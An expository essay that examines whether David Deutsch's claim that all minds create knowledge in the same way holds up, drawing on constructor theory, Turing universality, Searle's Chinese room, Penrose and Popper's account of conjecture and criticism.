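# Substrate independence of epistemology: do the same rules of knowledge creation hold for biological and artificial minds?

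## What does it mean for the rules of knowledge creation to be independent of the substrate?

The substrate independence of epistemology is the thesis that knowledge grows by the same rules in every thinker, whatever the thinker is made of. Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies what knowledge is and how anyone comes to have it. A substrate is the physical material that runs a process or stores information, such as neurons or silicon chips. If the thesis is right, a person and a thinking machine would have to find things out in the same way, even if they were completely different physically.

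In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), the physicist David Deutsch writes that all thinking entities, biological or artificial, must create explanatory knowledge, or understanding, "in fundamentally the same way". He takes his theory of knowledge from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people learn by guessing and then looking for errors in their guesses.

Others have taken up the view. The writer Brett Hall has built on it in essays and a book, and the investor Naval Ravikant joined Hall to interview Deutsch for Naval's *David Deutsch* (2023). A follower who posted *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence* on the forum LessWrong gave it an especially strong form: artificial minds will learn by guessing and criticism or not at all, and better hardware will give them no greater potential than people have. (Critical rationalism is the name of Popper's philosophy.)

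Deutsch reserves the word "thinking" for processes that can create explanatory knowledge, so a chess program that wins by other means does not think in his sense and is no counterexample to substrate independence. This is a fair definition, but if the only evidence that a machine thinks were that it works as people do, substrate independence would be true by definition and therefore uninformative. That risk is real because Deutsch also holds that outputs alone cannot prove intelligence, as Digital Trends reported in *The father of quantum computing believes AGI will be a person*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is an artificial system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.) To have content, the claim needs some way to recognise an explanation without first asking how its maker arrived at it.

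### The same information in different materials

Someone adding 27 and 15 on an abacus slides beads until the units column overflows, then moves one more bead in the tens column. On paper, a child writes a 2 and carries a 1. A chip holds the numbers as patterns of high and low voltage, 11011 and 01111, and its circuits produce 101010, which is 42 in binary. The answer is the same in all three, although wood, ink and silicon have little in common physically.

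In *Constructor Theory of Information*, Deutsch and Marletto (2014) tried to state exactly what such systems share. Constructor theory is a proposal to express the laws of physics in terms of which transformations are possible and which are impossible. In this theory, a physical system can carry information if it has a set S of at least two possible states that meets two conditions. First, it must be possible to rearrange the states in S in any way, turning each into any other. Second, it must be possible to copy them, meaning that a single device could take one system in any state x from S and another in a blank state x₀, and leave both in state x.

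(x, x₀) → (x, x), for every x in S

An abacus column with ten bead positions meets the conditions, and so does a box on a form where a clerk may write and rewrite a digit. The conditions don't depend on whether the medium is wood or paper. Deutsch and Marletto call information substrate-independent in this sense, that laws can refer to it without regard to the medium. They also call it interoperable, meaning that it can move from one kind of medium to another without losing any of its properties as information. Deutsch (2012) had already drawn the practical consequence in *Constructor Theory* that the laws of physics permit copying information from any such medium to any other with the same or greater capacity.

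All this is a conjecture about physics, and it could have been false. It has a known limit, because quantum theory forbids a device that can copy arbitrary quantum states. This kind of interoperability therefore applies only to classical information, the kind in books and digital computers.

### Copying knowledge and creating it

In *Knowledge Creation*, Hall follows an explanation from a pattern of firing neurons to ink on a page, points of light on a screen, voltages in a computer, and finally sound waves on their way to someone else's ears. Its content stays the same throughout. Hall then asks where the explanation originally came from, and answers that nobody yet knows. People clearly create explanations, but no one can write the program that does it.

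Copying knowledge and creating it are different processes, and only copying is well understood. A photocopier can reproduce *On the Origin of Species* without an error, but it could not have written a page of it. Explanations are easy to transfer from paper to a computer, which is evidence about how knowledge can be stored and transmitted. It leaves open whether an artificial mind would have had to develop the theory the way Darwin did.

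Popper's followers deny that one mind can copy an idea from another as a disk copies a file. In an interview with the AI company Sana, published as *David Deutsch*, Deutsch rejected what Popper called the bucket theory of the mind, the idea that people pour knowledge into one another. He said the receiver has to conjecture what the knowledge might be, using the other person's words and behaviour as clues, which is why no two people have quite the same version of their native language. *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence* argues that programmers likewise could not give an AI knowledge by editing its memory, and could only present an idea and persuade the AI to re-create it.

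That extension is hard to reconcile with substrate independence. If a mind is a program, then its knowledge is present in some physical state, and a copy of the whole program would include that knowledge. Deutsch himself discusses an AGI that makes a running copy of itself. He also told the podcaster Sam Harris (2016), in *Surviving the Cosmos*, that nanosurgery could in principle implant ideas in a chimpanzee's brain and make the animal, in effect, a person. A narrower version of the prohibition survives and is still useful. Having a sentence in memory is not the same as understanding it, and on Popper's view, coming to understand it takes the same kind of work as creating a new idea.

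### Two accounts of knowledge

So far "knowledge" has gone without a definition, and philosophers disagree about what the definition should be. The account that students usually meet first is justified true belief. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out in *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), a subject S knows a proposition P if and only if:

1. P is true;
2. S believes P;
3. S has justification for believing P.

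The third condition rules out lucky guesses. Someone who decides, for no reason, that a coin will land tails does not know it, even if tails comes up. Nearly all epistemologists now think the three conditions are still not sufficient for knowledge. The Indian philosopher Dharmottara described the problem around the year 770. Thirsty travellers see what looks like water and walk to the spot. What they saw was a mirage, but they find real water there under a rock. They had some reason for their belief, but it was true only by luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the account was never as widely accepted as is usually claimed, since it was formulated mostly by its critics. Most epistemologists still regard each condition as necessary, and the second requires a believer.

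Deutsch holds that knowledge needs no knowing subject, an idea he credits to Popper. He defines knowledge as information which, once it exists physically in a suitable environment, tends to cause itself to remain so, surviving criticism, testing, random noise and error-correction. His example is the genes in an organism's DNA, which cause the environment to turn raw materials into another organism with the same genes, and so keep themselves, rather than their mutated rivals, in existence. In science, he told Harris, the genuine piece of knowledge is the sheet of paper that its author doesn't throw away and that others go on to publish and study. Nobody has to believe what is on it. A scientist can work on a theory without believing it, just as a judge can apply the law properly without believing either side's case.

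The role of truth in this account is not consistent. Deutsch described knowledge to Harris as saying something true and useful about the world, but the 2012 definition mentions neither truth nor usefulness. A master's thesis by Molnar (2021), *The Replicator Theory of Knowledge*, restates Deutsch's view as one on which knowledge is neither justified nor true. If persistence alone were enough, many bad ideas would count as knowledge. Deutsch describes prehistoric cultures that kept their ideas intact for thousands of centuries by crushing anyone who might have improved on them. His constructor-theory paper provides material for a possible reply, which is that such a culture does contain knowledge of how to make each generation preserve its ideas, however false those ideas are about everything else. This reply works, but it uses "knowledge" in a sense far from the ordinary one.

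The two accounts raise different questions about a machine. On the justified-true-belief account, the question is whether the machine has beliefs and the right kind of support for them. On the Popper–Deutsch account, even a library holds knowledge, so the question is whether the machine can create it. Deutsch limits his claim to explanatory knowledge because natural selection created the knowledge in genes without understanding any of it.

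### Material, design and resources

People adding on an abacus and on paper use different materials but follow the same procedure, carrying when they reach ten. A computer chip carries at two because it is designed to add in binary, which anyone can also do with a pencil. The procedure therefore belongs to the design, which for a mind means its architecture, its way of learning and the assumptions it starts with. Material and design are both distinct from resources, which are the time, memory, energy and data available. An abacus with only two columns cannot show 100, although its beads and carrying rule are the same as those of a larger one.

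Deutsch relied on a similar distinction when Harris compared people faced with a superintelligence to a chicken faced with quantum computation. Deutsch answered that the chicken's neurons are probably fast enough, but that it lacks memory and the knowledge of how to learn a language or what an explanation is. He guessed that a chimpanzee has enough memory and lacks only the knowledge. In the terms used here, the chicken lacks both the resources and the design, while the chimpanzee lacks only the design, so neither is limited by the material its brain is made of.

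Strictly, "substrate independence" means only that the material a mind is made of makes no difference to the rules by which it creates knowledge. Deutsch makes a much stronger claim, that the same rules hold for every design that can think at all. A philosopher could accept the first claim and reject the second, holding that silicon organised like a brain would learn like a brain, but that some other organisation, in silicon or in neurons, would learn by different rules.

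Deutsch's low opinion of today's AI fits the same division. According to Digital Trends, he thinks language models are not the path to AGI because they offer correlations and no explanations. The blogger lukstafi, in *What Breadth Reaches*, rightly describes this objection as "methodological rather than material". For Deutsch, whether a system thinks depends on its design. He expects systems that do think to differ only in knowledge, speed and memory, because any universal computer can emulate any other.

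### Four readings of "the same way"

Even with material, design and resources apart, "fundamentally the same way" can mean several things.

| Reading | What all thinkers would share | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Same constraints | Conditions that any process must satisfy to produce knowledge | A process that produces knowledge without satisfying them |
| Same norms | Standards that separate good theories and inferences from bad ones | Two minds with conflicting standards, neither of them mistaken |
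| Same methods | The procedure by which they meet the standards | A mind that meets them by another procedure |
| Same reach | The range of things they could come to understand | An explanation open to one thinker and closed for good to another |

Two thinkers can face the same constraint and handle it differently. In chess, the tree of possible continuations is finite but far too big for either a grandmaster or a chess engine to search in full. As Deutsch describes it, programmers improve an engine by narrowing its search to branches likely to reach a fixed goal, whereas a grandmaster will occasionally try to win by way of an amusing arrangement of the pieces.

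A larger case concerns norms. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof met the strictest standard that mathematicians apply to one another. Alpöge and Claude wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows, and it passed. But the code runs to 17 million lines, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*, and Alpöge's attempt at a readable version exceeded 250,000 pages. No human mathematician works like that, though the methods were partly familiar. Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reprints a letter in which Alpöge calls the argument a descendant of one by the mathematician Stepanov.

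The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, deny that the norm was met even here. They argue that a proof must be shareable and intelligible and must give human beings insight. If they are right, logical correctness is only part of the standard. But a norm that requires human insight cannot apply to every possible mind in the same way, unless it is restated to require insight for whoever is doing the mathematics.

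Having the same methods is also different from having the same reach. If two computers run the same program but one has a thousandth of the memory, they follow the same procedure but will not get equally far. Different routes might also lead to the same reach. The physicist Michael Nielsen suggested to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Michael Nielsen*, that aliens would probably have very different science and technology from ours. Even if he is right, each civilisation might eventually be able to learn the other's science.

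Deutsch's essay shows why the readings need to be separated. He says that all thinkers create knowledge in the same way, but also that an AGI must choose its ideas by "methods, criteria, and objectives that are also the program's own". These statements are consistent only if all thinkers share the general process of alternating guesses and criticism, while their particular methods and criteria can vary. His followers are often less careful. *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence* argues that because people and AIs learn by the same process, no AI could have better potential than a person. This goes from a claim about methods to a claim about reach, which needs its own argument. Conversely, the universality of computers alone cannot show that all thinkers use the same method, because a universal computer can run programs that use any method.

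Whether machines could be conscious is a separate question from all four. Harris asked Deutsch to consider a superintelligent system with no inner experience. Deutsch found it somewhat implausible that creativity could reach the human level without consciousness, but he granted the supposition and argued that such a system would still need a morality, because anything creative has to decide what to do. He can set consciousness aside in this way because his definition of knowledge doesn't require a knowing subject, and so doesn't require anyone who feels anything.

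## What does the universality of computation prove about minds?

Deutsch's claim that thinkers differ only in knowledge, speed and memory depends on the theory of computation, and that theory began as a description of people doing arithmetic. In the 1930s a "computer" was someone who calculated for a living. The mathematician Alan Turing wanted to say exactly what such a person could do by following fixed rules. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, compared the person to a very simple machine. (The *Entscheidungsproblem*, or decision problem, was to find a mechanical test for whether a formula of logic is provable. Turing showed that there is none.)

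### One machine that can do the work of the others

Turing's machine has a paper tape divided into squares. It scans one square at a time and is always in one of a finite number of states. The state and the scanned symbol together determine what the machine does next. It may write or erase a symbol, move one square left or right, and change state. Turing's first example uses four rules to print 0 and 1 alternately forever, with a blank square after each digit.

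| State | Action on a blank square | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | print 0, move right | 2 |
| 2 | move right | 3 |
| 3 | print 1, move right | 4 |
| 4 | move right | 1 |

Turing then turned tables like this into strings of letters, and the letters into digits. The whole machine above becomes the number 31332531173113353111731113322531111731111335317.

Once a machine's rules are written as a string of symbols, another machine can read them from a tape. The tape of Turing's universal machine holds another machine's rules and a record of that machine's current state and tape. At each step, the universal machine finds the rule that applies, works out the change and writes the next record. Reproducing another machine's computation step by step like this is called emulation. With the right description on its tape, the universal machine can compute whatever any Turing machine can compute.

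The Church–Turing thesis, which Turing and the logician Alonzo Church reached independently, is that a Turing machine can carry out every "effective method". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) defines an effective method as one that consists of finitely many exact instructions, gives its result in finitely many steps, can be followed by a person with paper and pencil, and demands no insight or ingenuity. Church's definition was very different from Turing's, but the two cover exactly the same functions. An earlier version of the entry quotes the logician Kurt Gödel, who said in 1946 that Turing's work had given the first absolute definition of "an interesting epistemological notion", one that didn't depend on the choice of formalism.

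So at least one notion in the theory of knowledge, calculation by rote, is the same however anyone formulates it. But the fourth condition excludes insight and ingenuity, which people presumably need to come up with a new theory, so the thesis has no direct bearing on how anyone creates knowledge.

The universality of computation also doesn't rule out machines that could compute more than a person with a pencil. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary machine that takes one moment for its first step, half a moment for its second, a quarter for its third, and so on. It would finish infinitely many steps within two moments and could solve problems that no Turing machine can. Such a machine is logically possible, so if nobody can build one, the reason must be physical.

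### From pencil and paper to physics

*Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (Deutsch, 1985) replaced the thesis about rote calculation with the principle about nature that a universal computer "operating by finite means" can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. A simulation is perfect if some program makes the computer statistically indistinguishable from the system in any experiment that starts the two in corresponding states. A computer operates by finite means if, at each step, only a finite part of it changes, the change depends only on a finite part, and someone could write down the full rule for the change.

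If classical physics were true, a Turing machine would fail this test. A classical particle's position can take any of a continuous range of values, and there are more such values than possible inputs on a tape. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and argued that quantum theory is compatible with the principle. His computer can compute only those functions of whole numbers that a Turing machine can, although it does some tasks faster. Later writers often use a looser version of the principle, in which a universal Turing machine can simulate any finite physical system to any desired accuracy.

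*Darwin's Simuniverses* (Bédard, 2021) stresses that it must be possible to build the universal computer inside the universe. Without that condition the principle would be empty, because one can always imagine a computer outside the universe running the laws of physics, whatever they are. Bédard gives laptops and brains as examples of universal computers that exist inside the universe.

Deutsch said that the principle could be false. People can add, he wrote, only because the laws of physics "happen to" permit objects that behave as addition requires. No single experiment could refute the principle, since nobody could try every program that might simulate a given system. But it would be refuted if a theory that contradicted it survived crucial tests.

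### The argument about minds

Deutsch applies all this to people and AGIs in a few sentences of his 2019 essay and at more length in interviews. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. A human brain is a finite physical system.
2. A universal computer can simulate any finite physical system, given enough time and memory.
3. A human brain is itself a universal computer.
4. Any universal computer can emulate any other, given enough time and memory.
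5. Therefore a brain and an artificial computer can run the same programs, and their hardware limits them only in speed and memory.
6. Technology can equalise speed and memory.
7. Therefore people can think anything that an AGI can think, and an AGI can think anything that people can.

Premises 1 and 2 imply that a computer could do whatever a brain does. This is why Deutsch, in a 2012 essay on the Oxford Martin School website, said that AGI must be possible, even though he thought the field had made no progress in sixty years. Arguing in the other direction, from machines to people, requires premises 3 and 4. The best evidence for premise 3 is that people can follow instructions. Turing remarked in 1948 that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. Anyone who can follow the four rules in the table above can follow a longer set.

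In a conversation with Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch considered whether an ability such as love or mathematical insight might depend on a special part of the brain. He said any such part is connected to the rest of the brain by electrical signals and by chemicals whose concentrations change. A device that computed which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust could therefore do the same job, and someone born without that part could gain the ability by having the device fitted.

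Patel doubted premise 6 because he didn't think anyone could easily expand a brain's speed and memory. Deutsch answers that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than people, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. This is reasonable as a claim about what is physically possible. Paper and computers already extend human memory from outside, but people still have to take in the results at human speed.

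### What emulation costs

Suppose that a chip carries out a billion steps in one second, and a clerk repeats the work by hand at one step a second, without sleeping. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so the clerk needs

1,000,000,000 ÷ 31,600,000 ≈ 32 years.

If the clerk makes no mistakes, the last page will show the same digits as the chip's memory. Ten seconds of the chip's work would take more than three centuries by hand, so a series of clerks would have to hand the papers on, but they would get the same answer.

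This example assumes that the clerk does one step for each of the chip's, but an emulator of a different design usually needs several, because it has to look up the rule before applying it. The extended Church–Turing thesis is a conjecture about how large this slowdown can get. In one version, if any device solves a problem in T steps, a Turing machine can solve it in at most Tᵏ steps, where k is a fixed number for that problem. Even with k = 2, one second of the chip's work could become 10¹⁸ steps, which would take the clerk about 32 billion years.

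Quantum computers may exceed even that bound. A clerk could in principle simulate one by multiplying matrices, but the general state of 300 quantum bits takes about 10⁹⁰ numbers to write down, more than there are atoms in the visible universe. A difference of "only speed and memory" can therefore determine whether a computer ever finishes a task, and some problems are too hard for any feasible computer.

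### Finite memory and fixed wiring

No physical computer is universal in the strict sense, because a universal Turing machine has an unlimited tape and every real memory is finite. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ distinct states, and some computations need more. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence*, a summary of a blog critique of Deutsch, adds that people with radically extended brains would have a different kind of intelligence, so their abilities would not show that people today are universal.

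The usual reply is that any finished computation uses only a finite part of the tape, so it is enough to be able to add memory when it runs out, as the clerk can buy more paper. Deutsch conceded to Patel that he doesn't literally mean "any" when he says a brain can run "any" program, because people die and some calculations would outlast the universe. The reply works for methods, since adding memory doesn't change the procedure. It is less convincing about reach, because people can reasonably disagree about whether a thinker who adds memory through notebooks or implants is still the same thinker.

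A second difficulty is that a universal computer runs whatever program someone loads into it, but nobody can wipe a brain and load a new program. The clerk can still carry out a new program by following written instructions, which requires no rewiring. But this is slow, and the clerk may not know what the steps are for.

Learning is a better route when it works. Deutsch gives the example of Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it. Some of Deutsch's relatives were forced to migrate and quickly came to speak languages they had never wanted to learn. Patel raised a harder case. In an American literacy survey, 21 to 24 per cent of adults scored at the lowest level and could not, for instance, total a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch replied that for so large a share of the population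 the cause is "definitely" software, meaning what people have learned and the culture they learned it in.

The theory of computation doesn't support Deutsch that far, because it is consistent with people being born with different programs and with brains that differ in speed and memory. He accepts that the software can be partly genetic, but denies that this makes it unchangeable. Universality does rule out a program that could never run in neurons, however much time and memory it had. How much a particular person can learn in a lifetime is an empirical question.

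### Physics that no computer could simulate

The mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose rejects premise 2. He starts from Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of mechanical rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement of arithmetic unproved. Penrose argues that mathematicians can see that the statement is true, so their understanding cannot consist in following any such rules. He concludes that the brain uses a physical process that no Turing machine can simulate, and he proposes that this process involves both quantum theory and gravity.

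Critics answer that the unproved statement is true only if the rules are consistent. If mathematicians were running a very complicated program, they might well not be able to tell whether it was consistent, and they do make mistakes. Penrose's argument is also weakened by the fact that Claude, which helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, runs on ordinary digital chips. Human mathematicians might still work differently, but it is now much harder to argue that deep mathematics requires uncomputable physics.

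According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is still an open question whether the principle is true of physics in general. In 1981 Pour-El and Richards showed that a familiar wave equation can turn computable starting conditions into behaviour that no Turing machine can approximate, although nobody knows whether those starting conditions could occur in nature. The column *Quantized* points out that no one has derived the principle from the laws of physics, partly because no one yet knows how to combine quantum mechanics with general relativity. In the Oxford Martin School essay, Deutsch says that universality "follows from the known laws of physics", which is a stronger claim than the one in his 1985 paper, which argued only that quantum theory is compatible with it.

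In the same essay Deutsch said that he and most researchers on quantum computation find it implausible that exotic physics explains what is special about the brain, but he left his reasons for another occasion. One good reason is that neurons are warm and their signals vary at random, so a brain could hardly rely on differences in the hundredth decimal place of a voltage. A simulation with errors smaller than this noise should think as well as the original, even if its thoughts took a different course.

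If Penrose were right, ordinary computers could not do everything that brains do. That would not prove that thinking has to be biological, because an engineer might build a device that used the same unknown process.

### Simulated storms and simulated proofs

The philosopher John Searle accepted that a computer could simulate the operations of a brain, but denied that the simulation would understand anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes his thought experiment, in which an English speaker who knows no Chinese sits in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of instructions for manipulating them. When questions in Chinese come in, the person follows the book and sends out answers that a Chinese speaker might have written, but still understands no Chinese.

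Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, concluded that running a program is never enough for intentionality, the property of thoughts being about something. A machine with intentionality would need causal powers equal to those of a brain, and simulating a brain doesn't provide them, just as simulating a storm doesn't make anyone wet. As far as this argument goes, silicon might have those powers, but not just because it ran the right program.

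In the Oxford Martin School essay, Deutsch replies to Searle's separate complaint that the computer is only the latest metaphor for the mind, after the steam engine and the telegraph. Deutsch answers that the universality of computation makes the computer more than a metaphor. This is an argument that computers can simulate brains, which Searle had already granted, so it doesn't answer the Chinese room argument.

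There is a better reply where knowledge is concerned. A storm requires actual wind and water, whereas a proof requires only that its steps follow logically. If a simulated mathematician proves a theorem, the printout is an actual proof that anyone can check. If a simulated chemist predicts that a new compound melts at 80 degrees, a human chemist can make some and heat it. Consciousness has no product that anyone could test outside the computer in this way. A simulated patient might print "I am in pain", but that would not help doctors determine whether it felt pain.

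The force of Searle's objection depends on what knowledge is. On the Popper–Deutsch account, knowledge needs no knowing subject, so the room could produce knowledge whether or not anyone in it understood Chinese. The justified-true-belief account requires a believer, and if Searle is right, the room believes nothing. Deutsch can't dismiss the objection entirely, though, because he defines thinking as the creation of understanding. To answer Searle, he has to hold that understanding something is nothing more than being able to explain it and criticise the explanation.

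The Chinese room also exposes a gap between steps 5 and 7. Suppose the clerk's 32 years of work emulate one second of an AGI's life, in which the AGI thinks of a new theory. The clerk has carried out every step but may not understand the theory. If, as a common answer to Searle holds, the whole system of clerk and papers does the understanding, then the AGI has understood the theory and the clerk must still learn it in the ordinary way. Running a program that has a thought is different from having the thought, so step 7 needs the extra assumption that people can learn whatever they can emulate. Anyone who believes that human comprehension has limits will deny this.

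### Good and bad reasoning on the same machine

Even if every premise of the argument from universality is true, very little follows about how minds ought to reason. Suppose two programs try to predict a coin that lands heads 80 per cent of the time. One counts the results so far and predicts whichever side has come up more often. It soon settles on heads and is right about four times in five. The other predicts tails after every run of three heads, on the theory that tails is due, and about four in five of those predictions are wrong. This common mistake is called the gambler's fallacy. A chip can run either program, a clerk can carry out either by hand, and a faithful emulation of a gambler will make the same mistakes as the gambler. Judging the first program better than the second requires a standard of good prediction, which the theory of computation does not supply.

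Of the four readings of "the same way", universality most supports shared reach, provided that memory can grow and that people can learn what they emulate. If the looser version of the physical principle is true, biological and artificial minds also share a limit, because no thinker can have a procedure that determines, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. But this limit also applies to pocket calculators, so it isn't specific to knowledge creation. Universality doesn't show whether the two kinds of mind use the same methods, because a universal computer can run any method.

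To get from there to a single method, Deutsch needs another premise, that only one kind of program can create explanatory knowledge. Deutsch does have such a premise, and he takes it from Popper. When his 2019 essay asserts that all thinkers must create knowledge in fundamentally the same way, it makes no appeal to universal computers. They come in several pages later, in answer to the fear that AGIs might one day be to people as people are to insects. Separated from the rest, the argument about method is short:

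1. Any process that creates explanatory knowledge works by conjecture and criticism.
2. People create explanatory knowledge, and so would an AGI.
3. Therefore people and AGIs work by conjecture and criticism.

If a program can carry out conjecture and criticism, universality implies that it could run in silicon as well as in neurons. The first premise, that only conjecture and criticism can create explanations, does not mention computation. But it has to rule out every other program that might create an explanation, and a universal computer can run infinitely many programs.

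## Must every thinker create knowledge by conjecture and criticism?

Popper's case starts from the claim that observations can't prove a general rule. Suppose someone marks points on a circle, joins every pair with a straight line, and counts the regions inside, with no three lines crossing at the same place. One point gives 1 region, two give 2, three give 4, four give 8, and five give 16. The number seems to double with each added point, so six points should give 32 regions, but they give 31.

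The counting was correct, and five results in a row agreed with the doubling rule. Plenty of other rules agreed with them too. If n is the number of points, one family of rules is

regions = 2ⁿ⁻¹ + c(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5)

where c can be any number. When n is a whole number from 1 to 5, one of the brackets is zero, so the second term vanishes and every rule in the family gives the right answer. For six points the rules predict 32 + 120c, which can be anything. A longer run of results would eliminate these rules, but anyone could write down a similar family with more brackets, so infinitely many rules always fit.

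Philosophers call the step from observed cases to a general rule induction, and David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that it is not logically valid. The machine-learning researcher vmasrani, in *An exchange with Bruce Nielson*, puts the point in symbols. Let G be the theory that all swans are white, let e₁, e₂ and so on be reports that particular swans are white, and let ⊢ mean "entails". Then

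G ⊢ e₁, but e₁, e₂, … eₙ ⊬ G, however large n is

not-e₁ ⊢ not-G

Europeans had seen only white swans until they reached Australia, where they found black ones. A single black swan was enough to refute the claim that all swans are white, however many white ones people had seen before.

In 1936 Popper heard Bertrand Russell tell a London audience that science has to assume some principle of induction. Popper stood up and said that he did not believe in induction at all. The audience took this for a joke and clapped. He meant that scientific theories are guesses, and that nobody needs to derive a guess from anything. His argument, with one step that Deutsch spells out, is:

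1. A general theory says more than any finite set of observations entails.
2. A thinker therefore cannot derive the theory from observations, and has to guess at least part of it.
3. Most guesses are wrong, so the thinker needs some way to find and remove errors.
4. Observations can help with this, because one contrary case contradicts a general theory.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 are logic, but step 3 is not. Deutsch supports it by saying that there are always many more ways of being wrong than of being right. A thinker who guessed correctly at the first attempt would have no errors to remove, but couldn't know that without testing the guess. Bayesians reply that evidence can make a theory more probable without entailing it, though Popper also denied that evidence can make a theory more probable.

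The argument does not depend on how human minds work. A chemist may think she derived a law directly from her measurements, or she may have dreamt it, but either way the law covers cases she never measured. If a machine with finite data arrives at a general theory, that theory also covers cases outside its data.

Popper discussed such a machine in a passage of *Realism and the Aim of Science* that vmasrani quotes. Steel and brass balls of several colours roll down a groove, one every second. Whoever runs this world might make steel balls come in threes, or make 40 in every 100 balls yellow. Popper agreed that a machine with a magnetic needle, a colour detector and a counter could discover these regularities and so learn from experience. But its builder would have had to adjust it to the kind of law it was going to encounter. Counting works only in some worlds, and the machine cannot establish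 by counting whether it is in one of them. Popper's argument therefore allows machines to learn, but not from data alone.

Deutsch holds, by the same reasoning, that people have to guess at one another's ideas. Someone who watches a neighbour cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather dry kindling has to guess that the neighbour wants to make fire, because the same movements could serve many other purposes.

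### A problem with Mercury

Popper summarised the growth of knowledge in a formula:

P₁ → TT → EE → P₂

A thinker starts with a problem (P₁), proposes a tentative theory (TT), looks for errors and eliminates them (EE), and ends up with a new problem (P₂).

The point at which Mercury's orbit comes closest to the Sun shifts a little with each circuit. Nineteenth-century astronomers could explain most of the shift by the pull of the other planets, but about 43 seconds of arc (43/3600 of a degree) per century were left over. One tentative theory was that an undiscovered planet, named Vulcan, was pulling on Mercury from inside its orbit. Another, from 1894, was that gravity weakens with distance raised to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. In 1915 Einstein proposed that gravity is the curvature of space and time.

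The next step was to eliminate errors. Astronomers looked for Vulcan during eclipses and could not find it. The Moon's motion ruled out the altered power. Einstein's theory gave the missing 43 seconds without any number he could adjust to fit. It also predicted that starlight passing near the Sun would bend twice as far as a calculation from Newton's theory suggested, and photographs of the 1919 eclipse matched this prediction. The new problem is that Einstein's theory conflicts with quantum theory, and physicists are still trying to reconcile the two.

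Nielson and Elton (2021), in *Induction, Popper, and machine learning*, use the same case to argue that science doesn't depend on accumulating similar observations. One persistent discrepancy in Mercury's orbit was enough to start people guessing at explanations, without their having to observe it thousands of times.

But the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit contradicted Newton's theory only if astronomers assumed that they already knew of every large body near the Sun. They had good reason to doubt that assumption before doubting the theory, because an unexplained wobble in the orbit of Uranus had led them to Neptune in 1846. In 1919 one telescope gave a result close to Newton's figure, and the astronomers set it aside because the Sun's heat seemed to have spoiled its focus. They were probably right, but this was also a judgement. Logic can show that at least one assumption in a set is false,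 but not which one, so a thinker has to make conjectures even while criticising.

Popper accepted this and treated reports of observations as tentative. The philosopher Lewens objects that science then consists of fitting one set of conjectures to another, and that Popper has no convincing argument that this fit has any bearing on truth. The objection does not affect steps 1 and 2, since thinkers would still have to guess. But it does count against the idea that guessing and testing are enough to produce knowledge, at least if knowledge must be true.

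### Selection without a thinker

Popper wrote that "from the amoeba to Einstein, the growth of knowledge is always the same," a line Cziko (1995) uses as an epigraph in *Universal Selection Theory*. An amoeba does not do science, so whatever it shares with Einstein must be more general than scientific method. The psychologist Donald Campbell tried to describe this shared process in a 1960 article, where he argued that creative thought works by blind variation and selective retention. Such a process produces variants without advance information about which will succeed, and keeps the ones that do. Campbell named the field evolutionary epistemology in 1974 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Evolutionary Epistemology*), but he refused to be called its founder because he thought the idea had been appearing everywhere for a hundred years (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Evolutionary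 Epistemology*).

A "blind" search need not be random. Campbell's example was a paramecium, a single-celled organism that, when blocked, tries one direction after another until it finds an open one. Cziko describes a thief with a stolen bank card who tries all 10,000 possible PINs. Even if the thief goes through them in order from 0000 to 9999, the search is blind, because a wrong PIN gives no clue to the right one.

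Natural selection is the standard case. Genes mutate without regard to what an animal needs, and the mutations that help it reproduce become more common. The immune system does something similar within a single body in days. The body makes huge numbers of immune cells in advance, each with a slightly different receptor, and a cell whose receptor happens to stick to an invading molecule multiplies. *The Evolving Mind* (1993) attributes this account, called clonal selection, to the immunologist Burnet. The antibody genes of the multiplying cells then mutate rapidly, and the cells that stick best multiply most. A leading theory in the 1940s wrongly held that an antibody folds itself around the invading molecule, which serves as a mould. On that theory the body would get its information directly from the environment, much as the mind was supposed to get knowledge directly from observations.

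Campbell claimed that such a process underlies "all genuine increases in knowledge" and every gain in the fit between a system and its surroundings. This claim is too broad for Popper's logic to support, because that logic deals with general theories and what entails them, and an antibody isn't a theory and nothing entails it. Campbell's claim is an empirical generalisation, so a single gain in fit that came about another way would refute it.

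### Explanations that are hard to vary

Most theories that agree with the evidence are not worth considering, even if they are easy to test. *The Structural Problems in David Deutsch's Framework and Brett Hall's Defense*, by the blogger sweetlyrational, quotes an exchange in which Hall remarked that testable theories are "a dime a dozen". For example, the theory that eating a kilogram of grass cures Covid is easy to test, but there is no need to test it.

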